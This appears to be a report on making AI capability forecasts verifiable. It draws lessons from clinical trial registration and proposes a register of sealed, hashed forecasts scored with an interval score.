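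In 30 training runs that differed only in their random starting values, induction appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm, or about 15% of the way through training. Howe then publicly recorded a prediction that induction would appear between 825 and 1,125 steps after the alarm, and trained new models with different settings. The prediction was correct for all ten runs of a wider model whose training text had less repetition, and for nine of ten runs on a different artificial language.

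Further tests showed that changing the learning rate (how far each training step adjusts the model) or the amount of text per step could more than double the gap. Howe therefore replaced the fixed gap with a ratio, predicting that induction would appear between 1.11 and 1.36 times the step at which the alarm occurred. The rule then held in all five runs of another blind test, which used a new learning rate.

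A rule based on loss ranked the 30 runs equally well by when induction would appear, but it was much less useful as a warning because it gave a median of only 50 steps' notice. Howe also trained ten models in a way that prevented induction, using a language designed so that looking back at the previous token was useful for another reason. The alarm went off in all ten, but requiring an early behavioural sign of induction as well removed these false alarms.

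The study is careful, but its models had only two layers and ran on one consumer graphics card. It also covered only one ability, whose precursor researchers already knew. For most dangerous abilities nobody knows of such a precursor, and a developer trains its largest model only once, so it cannot calibrate a rule on 30 runs. The preregistration also has a gap, because Howe recorded the predictions in a repository under the author's own control rather than with a third party.

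### Benchmark forecasts and work inside the labs

A forecast can be accurate about a benchmark and still mislead people about ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google had released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons for the same models were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the most capable models in September 2026, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, implying internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

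The 26.7-hour figure is itself questionable. Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into time horizons rather than using a METR test. Two months later, METR measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's 80% horizon is always shorter than its 50% horizon. Part of the 133-fold gap may therefore come from the conversion, although METR's harder tasks may explain some of the difference. This supports Naam's warning about extrapolation but is not evidence against METR's measurements.

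The two sides also measure human time differently. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for somebody with little or no prior context, such as a new contractor. OpenAI's researchers already know their projects, so a job that takes them 12 minutes might take a newcomer an hour. If so, the 33-fold gap would shrink to about 7-fold. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in METR's human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put the remaining gap between 3-fold and 15-fold.

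The comparison is especially sensitive to the 80% threshold. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The company's internal 50% horizon is therefore probably around two or three hours, compared with 12 minutes at 80%. METR's figure of 27 hours would be roughly 10 times the 50% horizon, rather than 133 times the 80% horizon.

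Tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to their length can produce this pattern. If a fifth of the requests inside a company are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the instructions are wrong, no agent can exceed 80% success at any task length, and every agent's 80% horizon falls to zero, however capable the agent is. Benchmark designers remove such tasks, and critics have raised this objection to Naam's comparison. Success rates also vary with the type of work. Udinmwen reports 79% for checking training runs, but only 25% for complex code that runs finished models.

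Even without these problems, ratios between time horizons are hard to interpret. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Raising a time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the same holds for work at OpenAI, a small improvement could move its 12-minute horizon to nearly 30 minutes.

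Naam's argument about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. A constant difference in how the two sides measure human time can't explain this, because it would not affect the growth rate. However, a fixed share of impossible tasks could still hold the 80% horizon down, and staff may give agents harder work as the agents improve. To tell these explanations apart, OpenAI could have newcomers attempt a random sample of its internal tasks and publish how long they took, how many they found impossible, and how the agents did on the rest.

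For now, the comparison shows that benchmark horizons are a poor guide to how much work an agent can do unaided inside a company, not that forecasts of the benchmarks themselves were wrong by a factor of 33 or more.

### Typical errors

A verifier can compare a developer's claimed error with the errors in the table below. A claim to have forecast a benchmark score to within 2 points would be ordinary if the new model used five times as much compute as the largest of the small runs. At 1,000 times as much compute, the same claim would have no precedent in the table, and the developer should supply the underlying data. "No evidence" means that these studies and forecasts give no error for that combination.

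| Measure | Up to 10 times the compute | About 100 times | 1,000 times or more | Forecast by date, compute unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | No evidence | No evidence | "High accuracy" for GPT-4, but no figure | No evidence |
| Negative logarithm of pass rate | No evidence | About 10% | Close for one group of GPT-4's coding problems, but no figure | No evidence |
| Accuracy on standard benchmarks | 2 points on average, 0.5 to 5.6 by benchmark (Krajewski and colleagues) | No evidence | No evidence | 8 to 10 points in tests on past models (Pimpale and colleagues) |
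| Agent score, best available setup | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | 6 to 11 points too high, on one benchmark |
| Agent score, fixed simple setup | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
| Time horizon | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | Pace of 0.66 or 1.04 for *AI 2027*; 24 hours forecast and 27 measured for Cotra, on a changed test |
| Timing of a new ability within a run | 24 of 25 blind forecasts correct, in two-layer models of similar size (Howe) | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |
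| Level of an ability that the smaller models lack | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence | No evidence |

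## What clinical trial registration achieved

Preregistration means depositing a dated prediction, and the method for testing it, with a third party before the result exists. Medicine has tried this on a large scale. ClinicalTrials.gov, the American public registry and the largest in the world, listed more than 316,000 trials by September 2019. Researchers have repeatedly compared its entries with the papers later published on those trials, so there is good evidence of what registration prevents and how people get around it.

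### The antidepressant trials

A randomized trial assigns patients by chance to a treatment or to a comparison, such as a placebo. Its plan should name a primary outcome, the measure that decides whether the treatment worked, and may also list secondary outcomes. Researchers can mislead readers by leaving a disappointing trial unpublished, or by publishing it with a more flattering outcome presented as the primary one. They can switch outcomes without inventing any data. If a useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to work on any one outcome, and researchers measure ten independent outcomes, the drug has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of appearing to work on at least one.

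Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) measured both practices in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, using the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) own register of trials. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in an application to sell a drug, state its methods in advance, and hand over the raw data afterwards. The team identified 74 registered trials of 12 approved antidepressants and looked for them in medical journals.

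| FDA's verdict on the primary outcome | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

The journals reported 51 trials, 48 of them (94%) as positive. The FDA judged 38 of 74 trials (51%) to be positive. Of the 11 papers that presented a failed trial as a success, nine omitted the result for the planned primary outcome and two gave it less prominence than a better result.

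The team also compared effect sizes, meaning the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation. The average was 0.31 across all the trials in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, about a third higher. For the published trials alone, the average in the FDA's data was 0.37. Roughly 0.06 of the 0.10 difference therefore came from missing trials and 0.04 from the way papers reported the others. A list of trials alone would have revealed the missing ones but not the misreporting.

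Turner and colleagues could not tell whether authors had held papers back or journals had rejected them. The pattern persisted when *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* (2018) added 31 trials of newer antidepressants. Of the 105 trials, companies published all but one of the 53 positive ones and 25 of the other 52, and the articles presented ten of those 25 as positive.

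The FDA had the full record throughout, but doctors relied on the journals. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team had to get paper copies of the FDA's reviews from colleagues who had used the Freedom of Information Act. A register that outsiders can barely see protects only the regulator's decisions.

### How public registration works

A 1997 law created ClinicalTrials.gov. Researchers enter a trial's purpose and design, who may take part, and which primary and secondary outcomes they will measure and when. The registry dates each entry and keeps earlier versions, so anyone can look up what the researchers planned before the trial began.

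Medical journals gave researchers the first strong incentive to register trials. From 2005, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it in a member journal. The rule was easy for journals to adopt, and researchers who broke it risked losing publications they badly wanted.

The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 went further by requiring researchers to post results on the registry, whether or not a journal accepted a paper. Results are due one year after the last patient's final visit for measuring the primary outcome. *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) describes a decade of confusion over which trials the law covered. A detailed rule settled this in January 2017, and the first results under it came due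 a year later.

The law still leaves out many trials. It exempts the earliest tests of a drug in people and small feasibility studies of devices. Trials of surgical techniques and talking therapies are probably exempt too, according to *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* from Oxford's Bennett Institute, which monitors compliance. Researchers can also apply to delay posting results by up to two years, for example while a drug awaits approval.

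Clinical Research News' *FDA Releases Civil Money Penalties Procedures For Not Posting Clinical Trials, Results* (2020) describes the steps leading to a fine for missing results. The FDA first sends a warning and waits 30 days. If the results are still missing, it publishes a notice of noncompliance and allows another 30 days. After that it can seek a fine of up to $10,000, plus up to $10,000 for each further day. The Bennett Institute uses an inflation-adjusted daily figure of $11,569. At that rate, a year's delay would cost $4.2 million.

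### Late entries and changed outcomes

Three years after the journals' rule took effect, many researchers were still not following it. NEJM Clinician, a digest for doctors, summarises a check of 323 randomized trials that prominent journals published in 2008. Researchers had not registered 28% of them at all, had registered 14% only after the trial ended, and had given no clear primary outcome for another 12%. The other 147 trials, fewer than half, had an adequate registry entry. This figure overstates compliance, because the check accepted any entry made before the trial ended, while the rule required one before the first patient enrolled.

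Of those 147 trials, 46 (31%) showed a discrepancy between the registered outcomes and the published ones. The investigators could assess how the discrepancy affected the results in 23 of these, and in 19 it favoured a statistically significant finding. If researchers had changed outcomes for neutral reasons, such as a faulty measuring device, the changes should have favoured significance much less often.

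Later studies found more registration but about as much switching of primary outcomes. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome and Reported Intervention Effect Size* (2019) found that only four of 559 published trials had no registry entry. But researchers had registered 16.5% of the trials after completion, and among the 389 with a clear entry made in advance, a third had changed at least one primary outcome. The earlier sample was different, so part of the fall in unregistered trials may come from how the investigators selected trials. In gastroenterology, *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* (2024) still found a major discrepancy in 27% of 285 trials, most often a change in when the researchers measured the outcome.

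These figures show that registration did not stop outcome switching, though it may have made it less common. Before registration, outsiders usually had no plan to compare a paper with, so nobody knows how common switching used to be. Readers can now compare a paper with its registered plan and be suspicious if the two don't match.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

The most dramatic evidence that registration changes results comes from heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all the later trials before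 publishing them and none of the earlier ones.

Registration is a plausible cause because 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their declared primary outcome. Without that declaration, almost half of the later trials might have claimed success, which is close to the earlier rate.

Kaplan and Irvin tested several other explanations for the fall in positive results. The share of trials comparing a new drug with a placebo, which is easier to beat than an effective older drug, did not fall. It was 60% before 2000 and 64% after. Companies helped to fund or supply 23 of the 25 later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. Selective publication would have had the same effect.

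Other explanations remained possible. Ordinary heart care had improved, leaving less for a new treatment to add. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones.

The trials also differ in what they measured, but this cannot explain most of the drop. Based on the outcomes that Kaplan and Irvin list, roughly half of the early trials judged success by a physical sign such as blood pressure or artery width, which is easier to change than the death rate, compared with only four of the later ones. Among trials that counted only deaths or events such as heart attacks, 7 of 13 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

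The timing of the registrations is a more serious problem. Twelve of the 25 later trials began before the 1997 law that created the registry, so their researchers cannot have registered them there at the outset. They may still have registered them before seeing the results, but registering a trial before publication is a much weaker safeguard than registering it before the first patient enrolls.

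Since every later trial was on the registry and no earlier one was, the data cannot separate the effect of registration from anything else that changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. Very large trials in general also often fail to show a benefit. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* (2024) describes 120 of them, of which 33 found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Kaplan and Irvin's comparison is good reason to suspect that researchers used to choose their outcomes late, but it does not measure how much registration reduced this.

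### When outsiders sent corrections

The journals' rule works only if somebody compares each paper with its registered plan. In late 2015, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (*COMPare*, 2019). All five journals were listed as endorsing CONSORT, a reporting standard that allows researchers to change outcomes if the paper declares and explains the change. For each trial, the team found the plan from before the trial began, checked the paper for every planned outcome, and wrote to the journal if it found an undeclared change.

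Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. Researchers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them.

The 87% reflects a strict standard, because one missing secondary outcome was enough for a letter and the team did not judge whether the changes affected a trial's conclusions. A planned primary outcome was missing altogether from 13 trials (19%), which is a better guide to how often readers may have been seriously misled.

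The journals published 23 of the 58 letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected all of theirs. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* accepted theirs online, and the *BMJ* formally corrected one trial report.

Some editors defended the changes. *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be poor ones, and that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a fair reason to change an outcome, but not to leave the change out of the paper. Two journals said they lacked space for every planned outcome, which is hard to reconcile with the number of unplanned ones they printed. *JAMA* said errors in registry entries were more a matter for those who oversee the registries. The *New England Journal* replied that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, a task that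 took Goldacre's team one to seven hours per trial.

The team published its working for every trial so that the journals and authors could check it. Their feedback revealed two mistakes among 756 discrepancies. Checking a paper against a plan is therefore slow but reliable, and the editors who did not act had enough evidence to do so.

### Missing results and unused fines

The duty to post results is easier to check, because a computer can compare the deadline with the date of posting. DeVito and colleagues downloaded the whole registry and found 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Researchers had posted results for 64% of these trials, and for 41% by the deadline. Compliance had not improved since July 2018.

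Differences between sponsors, the organisations responsible for the trials, suggest that concealment is only part of the explanation. Drug and device companies have the most to lose from a bad result, yet their odds of posting results on time were three times those of universities and other non-government sponsors. The odds for sponsors with the most trials were nearly 12 times those for sponsors with the fewest. US government bodies did worst, posting results on time for 31% of their trials. Lawyers quoted in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results* (Al-Faruque, 2026) say that many researchers do not know about the duty or forget the deadline. Once a trial was overdue, however, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, which fits deliberate concealment better.

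A result missing from the registry may still be available elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* (2025) followed 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017. Researchers posted results on the registry for 46% of them, but published results somewhere within five years for 81%. This offers patients some reassurance, though journal papers are where researchers switch the outcomes they registered for different ones.

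In April 2026, the FDA reported that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the law had no results on the registry, compared with DeVito's figure of 36% in 2019. The two analyses identified the covered trials differently, so the improvement may not be real. Results also arrive late for approved drugs. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Robert Kaplan, 2026) catalogued 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024, and found that results took more than a year to post on average.

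The FDA has hardly used its powers. In March 2026, it sent reminders about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. By July, the FDA's *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions* listed eight formal notices since 2021 and no fines. If all 3,000 trials had been overdue for those five years, a sponsor's chance of receiving a notice for any one of them would have been under 0.3%. The list includes response letters for six of the eight notices, dated three to ten months later, so notices may well work.

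After the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to do more, the agency agreed to publish its first-stage warnings but would not commit to fines, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*. There are some signs of stricter enforcement. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) describes two more letters that the agency sent in October. The European Medicines Agency has also begun enforcing its disclosure rules, according to GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026). It is too early to know whether either step has raised compliance.

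### Economics and the analysis plan

Economists who run experiments can register them too, and some go further by depositing a pre-analysis plan. A plan of this kind fixes the calculations as well as the outcome. It states how the researchers will define each variable, which data they will exclude and which statistical model they will use.

The difference matters because a registered outcome still leaves many choices open. Economists who register "household income" as their outcome can measure it by month or by year, keep or drop the highest incomes, and adjust for any of three sets of background factors. That makes 12 analyses, all consistent with the registration. Trying several and reporting the one that reaches statistical significance is called p-hacking. It can be detected across a large body of papers, because too many results barely reach significance.

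In *Do preregistration and preanalysis plans reduce p-hacking and publication bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of p-hacking in about 16,000 test results from economics experiments. They found no meaningful difference between registered and unregistered experiments, but significantly less p-hacking in those with a complete analysis plan. Economists chose whether to write a plan, so part of that difference may exist because more careful researchers wrote them. However, economists also chose whether to register, and those who did showed no less p-hacking.

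### Five conditions

The FDA's review of new drugs is the best example of registration working. Companies could present antidepressant trials in journals as 94% positive, but the FDA found that 51% were positive. The FDA's review meets five conditions that public registration only partly meets.

| Condition | FDA review of a new drug | Public registration |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | Every trial the company intends to use in its application | Many trials fall outside the law |
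| A date before the data | The company files its methods in advance | Researchers registered 14% to 17% of published trials after they ended |
| Specific outcomes | Exact methods for collecting and analysing the data | No clear primary outcome in 12% to 13% of trials |
| Someone who compares plan with report | FDA statisticians, using the raw data | Outside researchers, for a sample of trials |
| A sanction | The FDA can refuse to approve the drug | Editors often decline to act, and the FDA's list shows no fines |

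Coverage comes first because a selective register can mislead readers as badly as a selective journal or an AI developer that publishes only its successful forecasts. National rules leave wide gaps. In October 2020, British universities had 1,468 trials without results on ClinicalTrials.gov, and *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2021) counted only four of these trials as subject to the US law. The count left out older trials that a court ruling had brought under the law earlier that year, so the true number was probably higher.

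A registry entry is useful only if it is both early and specific, because researchers can make a vague early entry or a precise late one fit whatever they found. Vague entries also prevent later checks. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration policy* (2018) could not compare 13% of 413 trials with their first registry entries because those entries were too imprecise.

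Spending seven hours comparing a plan with a report adds very little to the cost of a trial like those that Kaplan and Irvin studied, which cost more than $500,000 a year. The usual obstacle is that nobody is responsible for doing it. Journals leave it to readers or registries, and readers have no power to correct a paper.

The effect of a sanction seems to depend more on its likelihood than on its size. The possible fines run to millions of dollars, but sponsors have little reason to expect one. A journal's refusal to publish is a much smaller penalty, but it may have more effect where editors apply it. *Empirical evidence for outcome reporting bias in randomized clinical trials of acupuncture* (2015) found changed primary outcomes in 34% of papers in journals that required registration and 58% in journals that did not. Every trial in the comparison was registered, so if the journals' requirement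 caused the difference, it had an effect beyond that of registration itself. However, the comparison covers only 71 papers, and stricter journals may attract more careful researchers.

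## Registering and scoring capability predictions

The FDA can see a drug's failed trials because the company has to declare them in advance. Nobody keeps a similar record of AI developers' predictions, so a developer can make many in private and publish only the ones that came true. If a developer makes 20 forecasts, each with an independent 20% chance of being close to the result, the chance that at least one is close is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%.

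A successful forecast that a developer reveals only after the result is known is poor evidence of skill. If an expert's forecasts are close 80% of the time and a guesser's are close 20% of the time, the expert is four times as likely to succeed when each has to register one forecast in advance. But if the guesser can make 20 forecasts in private and publish the best, the guesser has a 99% chance of having a success to show, compared with the expert's 80%. Readers can't tell the two apart unless they know how many forecasts each one made.

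### Marin's public forecasts

Marin, a project based at the research organisation Open Athena, already registers its forecasts in public. It trains language models and publishes its code, experiments and training logs. Its *About Delphi* describes a test in which the team fitted a scaling law to the smaller models in the Delphi family and registered a forecast for the largest, which took 10²³ FLOP to train. The forecast extrapolated by a factor of about 300 and was within 0.2% of the final loss. OpenAI gave no such figure when it reported "high accuracy" for GPT-4.

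*Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports a registered forecast of 2.252 for the loss of a later model, which had 129 billion parameters but used only 16 billion for each token. The result was within 1% of the forecast, according to *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026). A 1% error in the total loss is a larger share of the loss that training can remove, because the total includes the floor. If the floor for Marin's text were 1.8, training could remove only 0.45 of the predicted loss, and a 1% error (about 0.023) would be 5% of that.

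The summary published with Liang's post describes the run as having beaten the forecast. A register should still count the lower-than-expected loss as a forecasting error, even though it is good news for the people training the model.

In August 2026, Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token, on 18 trillion tokens. The run requires about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming six operations per active parameter per token, which is 25 times the compute of the 129-billion-parameter run. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) links to a public prediction of the model's score on Paloma, a standard test of how well models predict text from many sources.

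The run finished on 5 November. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) marks several changes on the chart of the run's loss, including an update to the training data mix and two increases in context length. Anyone scoring the prediction has to know which of these changes it allowed for. Marin's choice of Paloma helps because the test text stays the same when the training data change.

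Marin keeps its predictions in its own GitHub repository. Outsiders can follow the run there, so quietly altering a prediction would be risky, but the project still controls the record. Other research teams have made smaller attempts. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 49 models give emotional support and added 11 forecasts about future models, each with a range and a value that would prove it wrong. The team registered these forecasts internally, as OpenAI did with its coding forecast for GPT-4, so readers have to trust the forecasters about the date. No leading commercial developer is known to have deposited a capability forecast with an outside body.

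### What the proposals would require

*Reproducibility* (2025) argues that AI journals and conferences should require preregistration. Journals gave medical researchers their first strong reason to register trials, but governments have more leverage over AI companies, which can announce results on their own websites. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes that national governments keep central databases of advanced models and require developers to report each model before its public release. Such a database could also hold forecasts, but developers would have to submit them much earlier, because by the time they are about to release a model they already know how well it performs.

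Belfield proposes that companies give notice before training starts, either to the public or to their home governments. The notice would cover the dates of the run, its compute and data, the location and security of the computers, and who will test the model and for how long. It would also state the expected capability level and whether the model will approach any risk threshold. Belfield argues that this would not be a burden, because companies already have all of this information and writing it down would cost a small fraction of the training budget.

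Belfield suggests stating forecasts in terms of the levels in companies' own safety frameworks, but these levels are very broad, which weakens the proposal. A forecast that a model will stay below a certain level is equally correct whether the model is mediocre or just short of dangerous.

Barnett and Thiergart would require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their safety forecasts, and to submit them to outside experts. One is that milder abilities appear before dangerous ones. Another is that the developer is tracking everything that improves its models, including data quality and new methods as well as compute. If the justifications were inadequate, regulators could halt development. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that several of these assumptions could not be justified, so their rule would probably have stopped work on high-risk systems immediately. A register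 of scored predictions is one way to build the track record they found missing.

*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, by Chan of the policy research organisation GovAI, proposes the most detailed procedure, called a prediction evaluation. A regulator receives a developer's test results for a finished model, builds more tests and describes them to the developer. The developer then predicts whether the model will pass each one, in a monitored setting and without being able to run the tests. The regulator compares the predictions with the results. A developer that did little better than chance might face more testing, stricter monitoring or a block on release.

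Chance is a misleading standard when most results go the same way. If a model fails 90% of the tests, a developer that always predicts "fail" is right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a better standard, a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size and training compute. Chan concedes that running more tests may be easier than asking people to predict the results. That is a strong objection for a finished model, but a model can't be tested before it is trained.

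*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes using registration to enforce an international halt on certain AI research. Organisations would file their research plans with inspectors, who would look for banned work. Scher expects this mainly to prevent accidental breaches and to leave deliberate offenders with fewer excuses. Nobody would score the plans, but Scher also suggests testing models for capability gains that the permitted work can't explain. A registered forecast would show inspectors how large a gain to expect.

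*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside agency run AI systems to make forecasts, instead of relying on developers' own. The systems would have read-only access to each company's code, training runs and research notes, and would forecast the probability of disasters. They would also forecast more frequent events, such as the benchmark scores of unreleased models, so that the agency could check their accuracy. A developer could not choose which of these forecasts to publish, though it might try to hide information from the systems.

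### A sample entry

Abaluck wants every forecast to be as precise as a contract on a prediction market, where the exact wording determines who wins or loses money. The table shows how this could look for an invented developer, on a register that covers every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. The public can read the open fields immediately and the sealed fields only after the result.

| Field | Sample entry | Open or sealed |
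|---|---|---|
| Run | Third run this year above 10²⁵ FLOP, starting from scratch | Open |
| Condition | The run reaches its planned compute by 30 June 2027 | Open |
| Measure | Share of tasks solved at the first attempt | Open |
| Test | 500 software tasks that an outside tester draws at random from a private pool after the run | Open |
| Elicitation | The tester's standard tools, with at most 2 million tokens per task | Open |
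| Forecast | 70%, with a 90% interval of 64% to 76% | Sealed |
| Planned compute | 10²⁶ FLOP | Sealed |
| Basis | Curve fitted to 14 runs of 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP; two more runs left out because of hardware faults | Sealed |
| Result due | 60 days after the run ends, or on release if sooner | Open |
| Amendments | None so far | Open |

The start of a training run can be hard to define, because developers often continue training an existing model and may let a successful trial run carry on. The register can avoid this problem by setting the deadline as a share of the run's planned compute, for example by requiring the entry before the run has used 1%. By then the developer has seen the beginning of the loss curve but none of the results it is predicting.

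The compute used to train any earlier model that the run starts from should also count toward the threshold. Otherwise a developer could split one large run into several small ones and register none of them. A large reinforcement learning run on a finished base model needs its own entry.

The condition covers runs that the developer cancels or cuts short. Their entries have no result to score but stay on the list, so that outsiders can notice if a developer abandons an unusual number of runs. Chan leaves open whether forecasters should give different predictions for different amounts of compute. Doing so would help here, because if the entry also forecast 55% to 69% at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the tester could still score a run that stopped at that point.

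Elicitation can change between the forecast and the result as tools improve. For example, a better setup nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. The tester should therefore use the registered setup, even if a better one has appeared. A regulator also needs to know what a model can do with the best tools, so the developer could register a second forecast, for the highest score the tester can obtain within 60 days.

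The interval has to allow for luck in the choice of tasks. If a model would solve 70% of the whole pool, its score on 500 random tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so even someone who knew the model's true ability would need a 90% interval about 7 points wide. The developer also has to allow for error in its curve, and the margin its software reports may be too small. *Conformalized Scaling Laws* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) shows that standard confidence intervals contain the true value less often than they should when a curve extends beyond the compute of the models used to fit it.

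A badly chosen date can make a good forecast impossible to score. *AI forecasting two years in* discusses a tournament in which people registered benchmark forecasts in 2022. The organisers asked about 2024 and 2030 but not 2023, so a review of progress up to 2023 could only partly score the forecasts.

Registered definitions sometimes turn out faulty. Howe decided in advance to count an ability as present once a model reached half of its own highest score. One extreme value late in a model's training made that definition useless, so Howe replaced it and reported the change, along with the predictions that failed. A register should allow such corrections but keep the original text, date the amendment and include scores for both versions where possible. The field for amendments would also record any change to the training data partway through a run.

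### Sealing the numbers

The most serious objection to public entries is that they could reveal trade secrets, because rivals could read the forecast and the planned compute. A developer can avoid this by publishing a cryptographic hash of those fields instead. The widely used hash function SHA-256, for example, turns any text into a 64-character code. The same text always gives the same code, changing a single letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct a second text that matches a given code.

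The developer writes the entry, adds a long random string and computes the hash of the two together. The developer then sends the hash to the register, which publishes it with the date. When the result is due, the developer reveals the text and the random string. Anyone can then recompute the hash and check that it matches the published one.

The random string prevents a rival from guessing the prediction from its hash. If both ends of an interval are whole percentages, there are only 5,050 possible intervals. A rival who knew the rest of the wording could hash all of them in under a second and see which one matched. A random 128-bit string multiplies the possibilities by about 3 × 10³⁸, which makes the search infeasible.

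A matching hash proves that the text existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since, but not that it was the developer's only forecast. A developer could seal 20 entries with different intervals that together cover every plausible result, then open only the one that turned out to be right, which would have a matching hash but be worthless as evidence.

To prevent this, the register should require an entry for every run above the compute threshold and accept only one forecast per run for each measure and setup. It should also list entries that developers never open and give them a worse score than the worst possible miss. Otherwise a developer with an embarrassing forecast would get a better score by claiming to have lost the random string.

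Such a register is practical only for large runs. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed around half of the new methods in two well-known models with less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. Scher knows of no way to find all the clusters of that size. Very large clusters are much harder to hide because, as Belfield points out, outsiders can often identify their energy sources, for example from satellite images. A regulator could therefore ask why a company with such a cluster has registered nothing for a year. The smaller runs listed under "Basis" are harder to check, and confirming the list would require inspecting the developer's records.

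Sealing a forecast also removes the warning it could give. If a government learns only after training that the developer expected a dangerous ability, it has lost its time to prepare. The developer should therefore send the full text to the government on the first day and give the public only the hash. Belfield proposes sharing sensitive details with governments alone, and argues that this raises no competition-law problem, unlike private exchanges between rivals.

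Opening an entry may still reveal too much if the planned compute remains sensitive a year later. A developer can avoid this by hashing each sealed field separately, with its own random string. It could then open the forecast for scoring and show the compute figure only to an inspector.

### Scoring forecasts

A register can exclude the vaguest forecasts by rejecting entries that omit the measure or the test, but it can't reject a forecast merely because its interval is wide. A forecast of "between 0% and 100%" is precisely stated and always correct. Counting how often results fall inside the intervals would reward such forecasts, so a scoring rule must also penalize wide intervals.

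The interval score does this. For a 90% interval from L to U,

score = (U − L) + 20 × (distance of the result outside the interval)

The distance is zero if the result falls inside the interval. The multiplier is 2 divided by the probability left outside the interval. That probability is 0.10 here, so the multiplier is 20. For an 80% interval it would be 10. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the model in the sample entry scores 78%. The interval of 64 to 76 is 12 points wide and misses the result by 2 points, so the developer scores 12 + 20 × 2 = 52. Chan's control group might have given a baseline interval of 60 to 84. That interval contains the result, so it scores only its width, 24. The developer's higher score means its forecast was worse than that of outsiders who knew much less about the model. The next table shows other possible results.

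| Result | Developer (64 to 76) | Baseline (60 to 84) | No information (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 12 | 24 | 100 |
| 78% | 52 | 24 | 100 |
| 58% | 132 | 64 | 100 |
| 90% | 292 | 144 | 100 |

The multiplier of 20 gives forecasters a reason to be honest. Raising the upper end of an interval by one point adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 20 if the result is still above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected score only while the chance of a result above the upper end is more than 1 in 20. The same reasoning applies to the lower end. Forecasters get the lowest expected score by leaving a 5% chance on each side, which is a true 90% interval, and a worse one if they exaggerate either their confidence or their doubt.

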